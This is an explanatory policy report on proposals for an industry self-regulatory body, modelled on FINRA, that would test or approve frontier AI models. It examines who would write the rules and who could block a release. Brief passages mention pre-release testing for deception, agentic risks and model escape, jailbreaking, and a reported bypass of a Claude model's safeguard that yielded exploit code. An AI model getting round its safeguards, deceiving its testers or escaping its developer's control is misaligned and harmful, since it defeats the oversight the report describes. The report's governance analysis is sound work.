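# Whether a self-regulatory body that approves frontier AI models is a government regulator in substance

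## What is the dispute over an industry body that approves AI models?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026. That year, several AI developers, American officials and legal scholars proposed that an industry-funded body should test such models before their developers release them. The proposals are usually based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Lawyers call FINRA a self-regulatory organization (SRO). *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Google and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, all want something similar for AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have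 also been planning their own body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

David Sacks, an investor and formerly the Trump White House's "AI czar", said in August 2026 that a "FINRA for AI" would be a new agency reporting to the government, not a self-regulatory body, and would test and approve models before release. The website Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that "the S part", which stands for "self", "is a total fig leaf". He made the same case on the 21 August episode of the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026).

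### What Sacks claims, and what he predicts

His argument has four premises, the last of which he leaves mostly unspoken:

- The body would report to the government.
- It would test models before release.
- It would approve them, so that a model without a pass stays off the market.
- Developers could not refuse to take part.

Sacks's argument about delays depends on approval being mandatory, because developers could otherwise release their models without waiting for it. In Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), he argues that the scheme could begin with a self-regulatory organization and eventually become mandatory.

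How many of the premises hold depends on the body's design and on the date. Hassabis wants developers to share their models voluntarily at first, and wants a pass to become compulsory once the tests have been shown to work. The body he proposes would therefore begin by testing models and answering to some degree to Washington, without the power to keep any model off the market. Mark Thomas, who proposed a federally supervised SRO in April 2026, would require more from the start. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) quotes him listing mandatory membership among the key features. Sacks is therefore right about where these plans are heading. The label "Trojan horse" is less fair, at least to Hassabis, because he announced the compulsory stage in the same document as the voluntary one.

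Even if all four premises were true, the body could still be a self-regulatory organization (SRO), because in ordinary American usage an SRO can be supervised by the state. FINRA is the textbook example, though a government agency supervises it and the law requires its members to belong to an SRO. Sacks seems to partly accept this. According to Shortform, he grants that FINRA is technically self-regulatory but complains that it protects the big banks. Much of the dispute over the word "self-regulatory" therefore applies to SROs in general, and the remaining question specific to AI is who makes the final decision on releasing a model.

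Sacks calls the body "a DMV for AI" because he expects models to wait in line for approval, as drivers do at a Department of Motor Vehicles. He also expects China to gain from the delay. Even if his description of the body is right, the delay might not happen, since a government agency can be faster than a private body. The record of approval bodies in other industries is better evidence about delay than the label he gives this one.

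Sacks also predicts capture, in which the largest developers would use the body against smaller rivals and open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that his company tries to make proposals that slow frontier developers and favour smaller competitors, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, sides with Amodei and points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and Kahn concedes that big chains probably find compliance easier. The capture argument is also in slight tension with the fig-leaf argument. Both may be right, since a government agency can serve the firms it regulates, but somebody worried about state power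 would want to limit the agency, while somebody worried about incumbents would want to make it more independent of them.

### What a test is, and what an approval adds

"Most capable at a given time" is a fair description of a frontier model, but a rule needs a fixed threshold. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 bases its threshold on the developer's size. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Other proposals rely on the amount of computation used in training or the model's measured capabilities. A threshold based on developer size would miss a small laboratory with a dangerous model. A capability threshold would catch it, but someone would have to test the model before knowing whether the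 rule required testing.

In a pre-release test, the developer gives outside testers access to a model before launch; Hassabis suggests up to 30 days before. Testers look first at the abilities that could do the most harm. His plan, as TechCentral reports it, lists cyber, biological and "deception" or agentic risks. To test for cyber risks, they might ask the model to find a flaw in software and write code that exploits it. For biological risks, they might check whether its answers would help someone make a pathogen. Agentic risks arise when a model acts by itself with tools, and testers can study them by giving it a goal in a closed environment and recording every step it takes. Testers also try to get around the model's safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking.

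All this produces findings but doesn't determine how anyone should respond to them. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past a safeguard of Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic, they did this simply by asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote exploit code. Anthropic disputed how serious this was because less capable rival models could do the same, while the Commerce Department placed the model under export controls.

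An approval adds a pass mark to a test, along with someone who has the authority to apply it and a consequence for models that fail. Testers could run the same protocol in both of Hassabis's stages, and the difference would be a legal rule that frontier models are "required to pass it to be deployed in the US market".

A law can require AI models to be tested without requiring anyone to approve them. Under the draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each covered developer and its models, and would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The evaluators could not block a model. Only the department could try to, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk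 would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

The practical difference is that when no one makes a decision, an approval rule makes the developer wait, while Anthropic's draft lets the developer release the model. Sacks's objection about a queue therefore applies much less to testing than to approval, even if testing is compulsory, as long as the developer may release the model when the testers run late.

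Even without a legal requirement, a release can also come to depend on a test if large customers, insurers or government buyers refuse untested models. It is hard to say how often this would happen. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that voluntary schemes have much effect. He says comparable international standards bodies worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

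### Two rival descriptions

Supporters of a FINRA-style body call the arrangement supervised self-regulation. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy makes the case for it in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). He argues that private laboratories recruit on market terms and that AI capabilities can change faster than federal rulemaking. A body funded by its members' fees could hire good evaluators and revise its benchmarks as the models change. It would test, investigate and recommend, while a federal supervisor, perhaps the Commerce Department, would approve, reject or rewrite any binding rule and review serious sanctions before they took effect. Hoefer summarizes this division as "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". He and Sacks agree that the body would answer to the government, but Sacks thinks this proves it is a government regulator in disguise,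 while Hoefer thinks it is what makes the arrangement acceptable.

The opposite view is that the industry would be judging itself with too little public oversight. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues from the history of finance that SROs can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. This worry applies most directly to arrangements with no supervisor, such as the accord on internal controls and outside auditors that Trump and executives of six technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord creates no penalties and names no agency to check compliance (National Law Review, *Trump’s AI Accord*).

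The objection is weaker against a design like Hoefer's, but it still has some force. He admits that FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms while an AI body might begin with a handful, which makes capture more likely, and he concludes that federal review has to be "load-bearing rather than nominal". The two camps perhaps disagree most about whether it can be. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, writes in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of these models or judging the laboratories' safeguards. If so, the supervisor may end up approving whatever the private experts send it, which is what Steele's side fears. And if the government built enough expertise to check their work properly, it would have less need for a private body.

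The dispute is over whether the body would be a "government" regulator, since hardly anyone denies that it would be a regulator. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes the administration's own plan as one for an "independent regulator" with industry input.

### Four kinds of self-regulation

Part of the confusion comes from treating self-regulation as one thing. The British legal scholar Julia Black separated four kinds in *Constitutionalising Self-Regulation* (1996), according to what the state does:

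- **Mandated:** the government requires an industry to make and enforce rules within a framework that the government sets, as with American stockbrokers and FINRA.
- **Sanctioned:** the industry writes its own rules and the government approves them, as when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves industry codes on children's online privacy.
- **Coerced:** the industry regulates itself because the government threatens to legislate otherwise, as American video-game makers did in 1994 when they set up their age ratings.
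- **Voluntary:** the state plays no active part; the Frontier Model Forum, an AI safety group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded, comes close.

Real bodies can fit more than one of these categories. FINRA is mandated, but it is also sanctioned, because the SEC approves its rules. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) looks voluntary, but the White House reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. That is well short of a threat, but it suggests the government cares about the outcome. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that even a purely voluntary promise can acquire legal force once a company makes it in public, since the FTC could pursue a laboratory that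 breaks it.

A private regulator can also lose authority to a government agency while remaining in place. According to the Cato Institute (2026), Congress left much of the policing of securities markets to private organizations in the 1930s, with the SEC in reserve. In 1975, it shifted authority to the SEC by making more of these organizations' rules and disciplinary decisions subject to federal approval or review. This is the best historical support for Sacks's suspicion, although Congress made the change openly and decades later, after gaps in the private organizations' work had emerged in practice.

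### What turns on the label

If American courts attribute the body's decisions to the government, constitutional limits apply, and a developer whose model fails could demand due process, such as notice and a fair hearing. If the body is private, a different constitutional objection arises, because private parties may not wield regulatory power unless a public authority keeps the final say. The body's status also affects its legal immunity. Courts have shielded FINRA from damages claims over its regulatory work, and an AI body without similar protection might face a lawsuit after every costly refusal. Competitors that jointly decide whose product may reach the market also invite antitrust scrutiny, though a statute or close federal supervision can sometimes displace antitrust law. A rejected developer might want the body to count as public for due process but private for immunity and antitrust.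 The distinction matters for political accountability too, because voters can punish a government that blocks a useful model or lets a dangerous one through only if they can tell that the decision was the government's. Wheeler fears that a process confined to the companies would give governments "cover to appear to be doing something".

### Seven questions to ask of any design

Since one word cannot settle all of this, it helps to ask the same questions of each proposal.

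1. **Who created the body?** Companies can do it by contract and Congress by statute, and a president can try by executive order.
2. **Must firms submit?** Congress did not generally require stockbrokers to join an SRO until 1983, so the answer can change long after the founding.
3. **Who writes the rules?** This includes the definition of "frontier". Hoefer would keep that decision away from the members, who could otherwise draw the line around their rivals.
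4. **Whose refusal stops a release?** It might be the body's own, a federal agency's or a judge's. In some designs nobody's does.
5. **Who appoints and removes its leaders?** Hassabis wants a board with a majority of independent experts, but independence means little if the companies can dismiss them.
6. **Who hears appeals?** Timing counts here as much as identity, because a developer that wins after its model has become obsolete has won very little.
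7. **Who pays?** Members' fees free the body from the annual budget process in Congress, and they also make it depend on the firms that it judges.

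## Who would write the rules and who could stop a release under each proposal?

The plans that appeared between April and September 2026 all borrow from FINRA, but they answer these seven questions differently. Thomas made the first proposal in April, in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), and revised it in July. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO) in June. On 14 July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a federally overseen standards body. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a plan Bessent had helped develop. SAFA, the companies' own project, became known in September.

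Little is known about the Bessent plan except that the regulator would be independent, follow FINRA's model and report to the SEC. The other four proposals compare as follows.

| Question | Hassabis's standards body | Google's FARO | Thomas's SRO (July version) | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it? | The United States, by means not stated | Federal policymakers, by means not stated | Congress, by statute | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, by agreement |
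| Must firms submit? | Not at first; later, to enter the US market | Frontier developers become members; audits start as voluntary | Yes | Membership undecided; no legal duty |
| Who writes the rules? | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The body, with federal experts and under an agency's veto | The SRO, with an agency's approval | The body |
| Whose refusal stops a release? | Nobody's at first; later, a failed test does | Nobody's in the steps set out so far | The SRO's, with an agency behind it | Nobody's in the plans reported so far |
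| Who appoints and removes its leaders? | Not stated; most of the board would be independent | Not stated; independent and industry directors would share the board | The board, subject to an agency's veto over new members | The companies' working group is discussing candidates |
| Who hears appeals? | Not stated | Not stated | The SRO's board, then the agency, then a federal court | Not reported |
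| Who pays? | Mostly industry | Industry | Compute providers, through a levy | Not reported |

### Who decides which models are covered

Thomas and Google would both apply the rules to any developer with a model trained using at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Thomas says only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. Google accepts the figure as a placeholder, though it thinks a count of operations catches some models that pose little risk and misses others that pose more.

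Both want a test of capabilities to replace the number, but they disagree about who should write it. Google would leave it to the body itself or to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal office without regulatory powers. Thomas would have the supervising agency decide and the SRO only advise, because the boundary determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules. Hassabis would have the standards body set the benchmarks that define a frontier model, so it would decide how far its own authority extends. Thomas's arrangement seems less vulnerable to capture, provided the agency has good testers of its own.

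SAFA would also write the benchmarks that determine whose models need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected in the first round, but that SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that these developers would then face an entry barrier they had little part in designing.

Thomas treats foreign and open models separately. Foreign developers would have to obey the SRO but could not vote in it, partly because their staff could not obtain the security clearances needed for sensitive cyber and biological tests. American cloud companies could not offer a foreign closed model until the SRO certified it.

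Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would come under the supervising agency instead. The agency could keep a registry of those that had passed publicly funded tests, and companies could deploy only registered models. A government agency would then be approving these models directly. Sacks's description fits this part of Thomas's design almost exactly, even though Thomas presents the whole as supervised self-regulation.

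### Who writes the tests

Hassabis expects the body to develop its first evaluations with the developers and to revise them perhaps every quarter. Later it would write its own tests and keep the questions secret to prevent overfitting, in which a model does well because its developer has tuned it to a known test. Secrecy would also shift power from the developers to the body, since developers that help write a test know roughly what it takes to pass.

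Government staff would also help with the testing. Hassabis wants the body to work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories in areas relevant to national security, which presumably include much of the work on cyberattacks and pathogens. A private body might therefore announce that a model had failed largely because of a government laboratory's findings.

Google's FARO would keep a collection of standards and benchmarks, again with help from federal experts, and could draw on the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines. Google hopes other countries would automatically accept models that the FARO had verified, which would make compliance valuable to developers even where no American law required it.

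Only Thomas sets out a full procedure for making rules. The SRO's technical staff would draft them, its board would vote on them, and the supervising agency would have to approve them. He worries that an industry body might write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop, so he would let the agency demand a rule by a deadline and impose its own if the SRO's response fell short. This combines two existing powers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity industry's reliability organization to propose a standard on a particular matter, and the SEC can rewrite the rules of the SROs it supervises.

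An agency with those powers could also take over the drafting for political reasons. Thomas would therefore confine the agency's edits to the SRO's subject matter, require it to give reasons and let courts review disputes. These limits would help, but the agency would still make the final decision on every rule unless a dispute went to court.

His two articles are less consistent on speed. In April, he wanted small changes, such as updated benchmarks, to take effect at once, while the agency had a limited time to suspend them. In July, he wrote that the agency must approve all new SRO rules because the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional limit on private regulators, requires government approval. If a new benchmark counts as a new rule, each update must wait for the agency, and the SRO loses some of the speed that is meant to justify it.

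### Whose refusal counts

The plans differ most on the last power Sacks objects to, the power to block a release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all propose bodies that can limit access to frontier systems deemed too dangerous. But the published designs are often vague about how such a limit would work.

Google's paper is the clearest case. A FARO would "standardize and verify" developers' safety practices before launch, which sounds like approval. The steps that Google goes on to describe are milder:

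1. The developer publishes its own safety framework, with risk thresholds and the safeguards that apply at each.
2. Independent auditors check once a year whether the developer has followed it, and the developer may correct problems before the report becomes final.
3. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer attests to the FARO that it has kept to the framework and applied appropriate standards for testing.

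The FARO itself does not pass or fail a model at any point in this sequence. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. Google adds that developers could later have to submit their models to audits of substance as well as procedure, but it does not explain what would happen if a model did badly. The comparison with FINRA, whose rules bind its members, suggests a stronger body than these steps would create.

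Hassabis's second stage goes further by making the tests compulsory. He also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough, a much larger power than holding back one model. But he does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, or which authority would order a failed model off the market.

Thomas would give the SRO the most power. Models would have to pass its safety evaluations before deployment, even if the developer uses them only internally. Staff separate from those who design the tests would also examine how developers choose training data, train their models and monitor them after release.

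His July article gives the government some of the enforcement power that his April article gave the SRO. In the April version, the SRO could suspend a model and impose fines, and in extreme cases a developer might lose the right to operate. In the July version, the SRO would handle examinations and lighter penalties, such as extra tests or stricter monitoring, while the supervising agency would concentrate on violations serious enough for a suspension or a substantial fine. The SRO, a private body, would still make the initial pass-or-fail decision, but the government would hold most of the power to enforce it.

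### Who chooses the board, and who pays

In his essay, Hassabis says only that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The claim that a majority would be independent comes from his interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), which also mentions winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Neither explains who would select these people.

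Thomas doubts that the board needs eminent scientists. Its members would have to judge disputes and resist pressure from companies and politicians, so he prefers people closer in temperament to activist investors. The independent members would outnumber the industry members by two or three. Member developers would elect the industry members, and each new board member would need majority support from both the industry members and the independent members. This should keep out candidates whom either group distrusts, but it would also give developers a collective veto over the people meant to oversee them.

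Under this plan, the supervising agency could reject new board members but could not dismiss sitting ones. Thomas considers that important because, after the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. An SRO's board, whose members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, would therefore be better protected from the White House than an independent agency such as the SEC. The protection has limits, because the president would still control the agency that approves the SRO's rules and budget.

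The first board would be harder to choose, since there would be no sitting members to select it. Thomas suggests that Congress either name the independent members in the statute or create a selection committee with representatives of industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics. Either way, public officials would help choose the first members.

Funding could also make the body dependent on the developers it oversees. In April Thomas wanted AI developers to pay fees. By July he preferred a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer would then have much influence through its payments, and the levy would also reach foreign models that run on American hardware. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum rate.

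Thomas adds a figure to Hoefer's point about recruitment, using about $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a high-quality AI engineer. He concedes that Congress could in theory let a government agency pay such salaries, collect industry fees and skip the usual rulemaking timetable. But he replies that Congress has never done this for a direct regulator, while it has repeatedly given SROs these advantages. That explains why an SRO might be easier to obtain, but it doesn't show that private status leads to better decisions.

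### From the Bessent plan to SAFA

The Bessent plan's most distinctive feature is its choice of the SEC as supervisor. The SEC knows more than any other agency about overseeing SROs. But Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and the arrangements for classified work needed to evaluate cyber and biological threats. Google suggests the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department instead.

Thomas would build the supervisor out of part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests AI models. The choice affects how much of the self-regulatory body's work the supervisor could check. If the SEC could not judge a test result, it could still check whether the body had followed its procedures, but it would have to rely on the body's judgment of the model.

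Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李 adds that the draft concerned a public-private regulator and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The order was probably a version of the plan that Bessent helped to develop, although the reports do not say so explicitly.

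On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The name SAFA and most of the details came nine days later from unnamed people familiar with the plan. They described four main tasks:

- supporting outside testing of models before deployment;
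- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- working out how developers should carry out the safety promises that they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

The companies had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members of the working group thought that CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex evaluations and wanted to supplement its testing. It was still undecided how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. According to these accounts, SAFA would set standards and might test models, but the law would not enforce any approval decisions it made. What enforcement powers SAFA itself would have, if any, had not been made public.

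Even this body could blur the line between government and industry, given the candidates to lead it. 李 names Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. Another candidate is the investor David Friedberg, who co-hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, already advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

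ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but 李 cautions that some people on the list had heard nothing formal. Former officials would give SAFA contacts and credibility but would not make it answerable to any agency.

SAFA had apparently not launched by early December 2026. The companies were aiming for the end of the year or early 2027. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories of September's White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a review by an independent committee of each company's board by 31 January 2027. Certifying those auditors would be an obvious job for SAFA, but the companies may well choose them before SAFA has certified anyone.

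### Licensed verifiers and direct government control

Some proposals would divide the work among several private verifiers instead of giving it to one industry body. Thomas's April article describes three versions. In one, a "regulatory market", a government-organized expert group sets the standards and licenses auditors, and a developer must get an auditor's approval before deployment. In another, "private governance", developers may join one of several government-certified bodies and gain protection from some lawsuits in return. If one member's failure leads the government to decertify the body, every member loses that protection, so members have a reason to watch each other.

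The third version is California's SB 813. As the bill stood in April 2026, a state commission would set standards and license "independent verification organizations", which could give liability benefits to the developers they verified. Verification would be voluntary, and developers could still release models without it.

Thomas argues that these schemes turn into SROs once their designers fix the flaws. For example, an expert group has to run its own tests to know whether auditors are doing good work, which duplicates the auditors' work. His argument is somewhat persuasive, but he overlooks that with several verifiers, no single private body can block a developer, and competition might keep the queue short. The drawback is that developers can look for the most lenient verifier, which a single SRO would prevent.

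OpenAI's June plan relies more directly on the government. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* summarizes it as a durable US framework with a strengthened CAISI. The plan would also turn existing and pending state rules from California, New York and Illinois into national law, an approach that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI's work on SAFA three months later need not contradict this plan, because a private body could write standards while CAISI tested models. Still, the company has backed both a government-centred plan and one without government oversight.

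Anthropic's draft bill draws a clearer line than any of these designs between the people who test a model and those who can stop its release.

### A refusal on day 28

Suppose a developer gives testers a model 30 days before its planned launch, and they refuse it on day 28. Hassabis's wording doesn't guarantee testers even that much time. He wrote that developers would share models "up to 30 days" before release in the voluntary stage, so a developer could comply by sharing a model a week before launch. Fortune (2026) instead describes the period as "at least 30 days".

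At a **purely private body** such as SAFA, the refusal comes from testers or auditors who apply the industry's own standards. The developer can launch on day 30 without breaking any approval law. The body might publish the result or expel the developer, if its members have given it those powers. The government could still act on its own authority, as the Commerce Department did with export controls on Fable 5. An appeal would go to whatever panel the founders had set up. A court would mainly ask whether the body had kept to its agreement with the developer, and would have little reason to decide whether the model was safe.

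The **supervised SRO** would refuse a release in its own name, under rules that a government agency had approved. Thomas's April article describes a similar case, in which a model scores above a threshold for biological risk and must undergo further tests. If the results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. A developer that released it anyway could face suspension of the model and fines with the force of federal law. The agency could go to court if the SRO did nothing. In the July version, the agency would be more likely than the SRO to suspend the model.

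Thomas wants contested findings to go first to a process for fixing the problem, and formal rulings to be rare. After a ruling, the developer could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court. He sets no deadline for any of these stages, so a developer that appealed would almost certainly miss its planned launch date. Repairing the safeguard and retaking the test would usually be quicker than winning an appeal. Suspension works only for a model that runs on computers the developer or a host controls. If the developer has published the weights, the authorities can punish it but cannot recall the copies.

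With a **licensed verifier**, a private firm that the developer chose has refused approval. Under a regulatory market, launching without approval would be illegal, so the obvious response would be to try another verifier. Two days might not be enough, partly because the second firm might have to repeat the tests. Under SB 813 as it stood in April, the developer could launch without approval but would not get the liability benefits. The licensing authority might discipline a careless verifier after a complaint, but that would not reverse the refusal. Thomas's account of these schemes includes no appeal against a verifier's decision.

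If a **government agency** has the power to approve models, its officials are the ones who refuse, and launching on day 30 despite the refusal breaks the law. The developer could ask the agency to reconsider and then challenge the decision in federal court, where judges tend to defer to technical findings that the agency has explained well. Anthropic's draft puts the burden of going to court on the government instead. The evaluators' bad report on day 28 would not block the launch by itself, and the Commerce Department would have two days to persuade a judge that the danger met the bill's high threshold. If it failed or ran out of time, the developer could launch, although the department could continue its case afterwards.

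## How does FINRA work, and how much of its power belongs to the government?

FINRA is a nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware. In 2025 it oversaw 3,184 brokerage firms and 639,723 people who sell securities for them (Sokobin, 2026, *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot*). FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) describes it as private and "responsible under federal law" for supervising its members. Most of its power comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which also gives the SEC some control over almost everything FINRA does.

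### Joining FINRA, and registering it

A firm that wants to deal in securities with the public effectively has to join FINRA. Section 15(b)(8) of the Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*, bars brokers and dealers from trading unless they belong to a registered securities association. The main exception is for firms that trade only on an exchange they belong to. FINRA is the only general association of this kind, so a firm that dislikes its rules can't switch to another.

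FINRA, too, needs permission from the SEC. Under section 15A (*Registered securities associations* in the U.S. Code), an association of brokers must apply for registration and show, among other things, that it can enforce the law against its members and that they have a fair say in choosing its directors.

Section 19, the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, gives the SEC 90 days after publishing a registration application to grant it or open proceedings. The SEC must register an applicant that meets the Act's requirements, even if the agency would rather regulate brokers itself.

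### One rule from start to finish

In 2020 FINRA proposed a rule for brokerages with unusually bad records. The rule would let FINRA label such a firm "restricted" and make it set money aside, partly so that wronged customers could collect what the firm owed them. FINRA had already consulted its members, but section 19(b) also required it to get the SEC's approval.

1. FINRA filed the text in November 2020, with a statement of its purpose.
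2. The SEC published the proposal in early December and invited comments.
3. The SEC then had 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings, and could take another 45 if it gave reasons. It opened proceedings.
4. That gave it until 180 days after publication, or 240 with an extension. It approved the rule at the end of July 2021, almost at the limit.

If the SEC had missed the last deadline, the rule would have counted as approved. The SEC also has limited grounds for rejecting a rule, because it must approve any that is consistent with the Act and the SEC's own regulations. The Act's broad aims, such as protecting investors, leave the SEC some room for judgment, but it can't reject a rule merely because it would have written a different one.

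Some changes, such as a new fee or a new interpretation of an existing rule, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. This is close to what Thomas wanted in April for updated AI benchmarks. If a rule already required "adequate" cyber testing, an AI body might present a new benchmark as an interpretation of that rule. Calling it an interpretation would be harder to defend if models that would have passed the week before now failed.

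Under section 19(c), the SEC could also have written the restricted-firm rule itself. It may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules after publishing its reasons and hearing from the public. The U.S. Code then treats the SEC's amendment as part of FINRA's rules, not as an SEC rule. This is a strong example of the fig leaf Sacks describes, although Thomas notes that the SEC rarely edits SRO rules.

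Approval of the rule didn't guarantee that FINRA would use it. SLCG Economic Consulting, cited in Fortune, found that FINRA labelled no firm "restricted" in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG, which advises firms involved in securities litigation, relied on public information, and FINRA may have had reasons that SLCG couldn't see. The rule also lets a firm avoid the label by cutting staff. Even so, given how long the rule took to make, one would expect FINRA to have labelled some firms.

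### One expulsion from start to finish

Fiero Brothers was a small New York brokerage. In 1998 enforcement staff at the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, accused it of manipulating share prices through short selling. A hearing panel ruled against the firm in 2000, and an internal appeals council upheld the decision in 2002. The NASD expelled the firm, barred its owner from the industry and fined them about $1 million.

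Up to this point, no government official had decided anything. The firm then had 30 days under section 19(d) to ask the SEC for a review, but it didn't. Applying wouldn't have suspended the expulsion unless the SEC ordered a stay. In a review, the SEC would have decided for itself whether the firm had done what the NASD said, whether this broke the rules, and whether the NASD had applied the rules in line with the Act. If the answer to any of these was no, the SEC would have had to set the penalty aside.

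Section 19(e) also lets the SEC cancel or reduce a penalty it finds excessive, but not increase one. A firm that loses at the SEC can go to a federal appeals court. After a preliminary ruling in *Alpine v. FINRA*, the SEC may now have to review some expulsions before they take effect.

FINRA sued to collect the fine in the Fiero case, and in 2011 a federal appeals court held that it had no authority to do so. Congress had let the SEC go to court over unpaid penalties but had not given FINRA the same power. FINRA's main leverage over a firm is therefore the threat of exclusion, which the Cato Institute says may amount to removal from the securities industry. A firm that FINRA has already expelled has much less reason to pay its fine than one that wants to stay. If Congress wanted an AI body to collect fines from a developer that had left the market, it would need to say so in the statute.

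### What the SEC can do to FINRA itself

FINRA is a private body, but it has a legal duty to enforce federal law against its members. Section 19(g) requires it to enforce the Act, the SEC's regulations and its own rules "absent reasonable justification or excuse".

The duty doesn't fix how many cases FINRA must bring, so FINRA has some discretion. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) quotes a lawyers' analysis that found a "significant reining-in" of enforcement in FINRA's disciplinary statistics for 2025. It also reports that executives of small brokerages have long complained that FINRA targets them. That complaint only weakly supports Sacks's claim that FINRA protects the big banks, because small firms make up 2,832 of the 3,184 members and even a neutral regulator would probably bring most of its cases against them.

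If FINRA fails in its duty, section 19(h) lets the SEC censure it, restrict its activities, revoke its registration or suspend that registration for up to a year. The SEC can also remove a FINRA director or officer who wilfully breaks the rules, abuses their authority or fails to enforce the rules without a good excuse, and it can suspend or expel a FINRA member directly. Each of these sanctions requires a hearing and specific findings.

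The SEC has used these powers against FINRA's predecessor, the NASD. In 1996 it censured the NASD for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who had kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement. The episode is good evidence that an industry body can neglect its duties when large members profit from the neglect. The SEC did catch the failure, but outside academics had published evidence of the pricing pattern two years earlier.

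The SEC has much less say over FINRA's people and money. Thomas counts 12 public governors on the board and 10 from the industry, and public governors may have no material business relationship with a member firm. Neither the president nor the SEC appoints them. FINRA spends more than $1 billion a year and says the money comes mainly from members' regulatory fees, charges for services and data, and contracts to do work for other regulators. Section 19 does not require the SEC to approve FINRA's budget. The supervisor of Thomas's AI body would have more control over the body's money than the SEC has over FINRA's, but less power to remove directors.

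### How authority moved to the SEC

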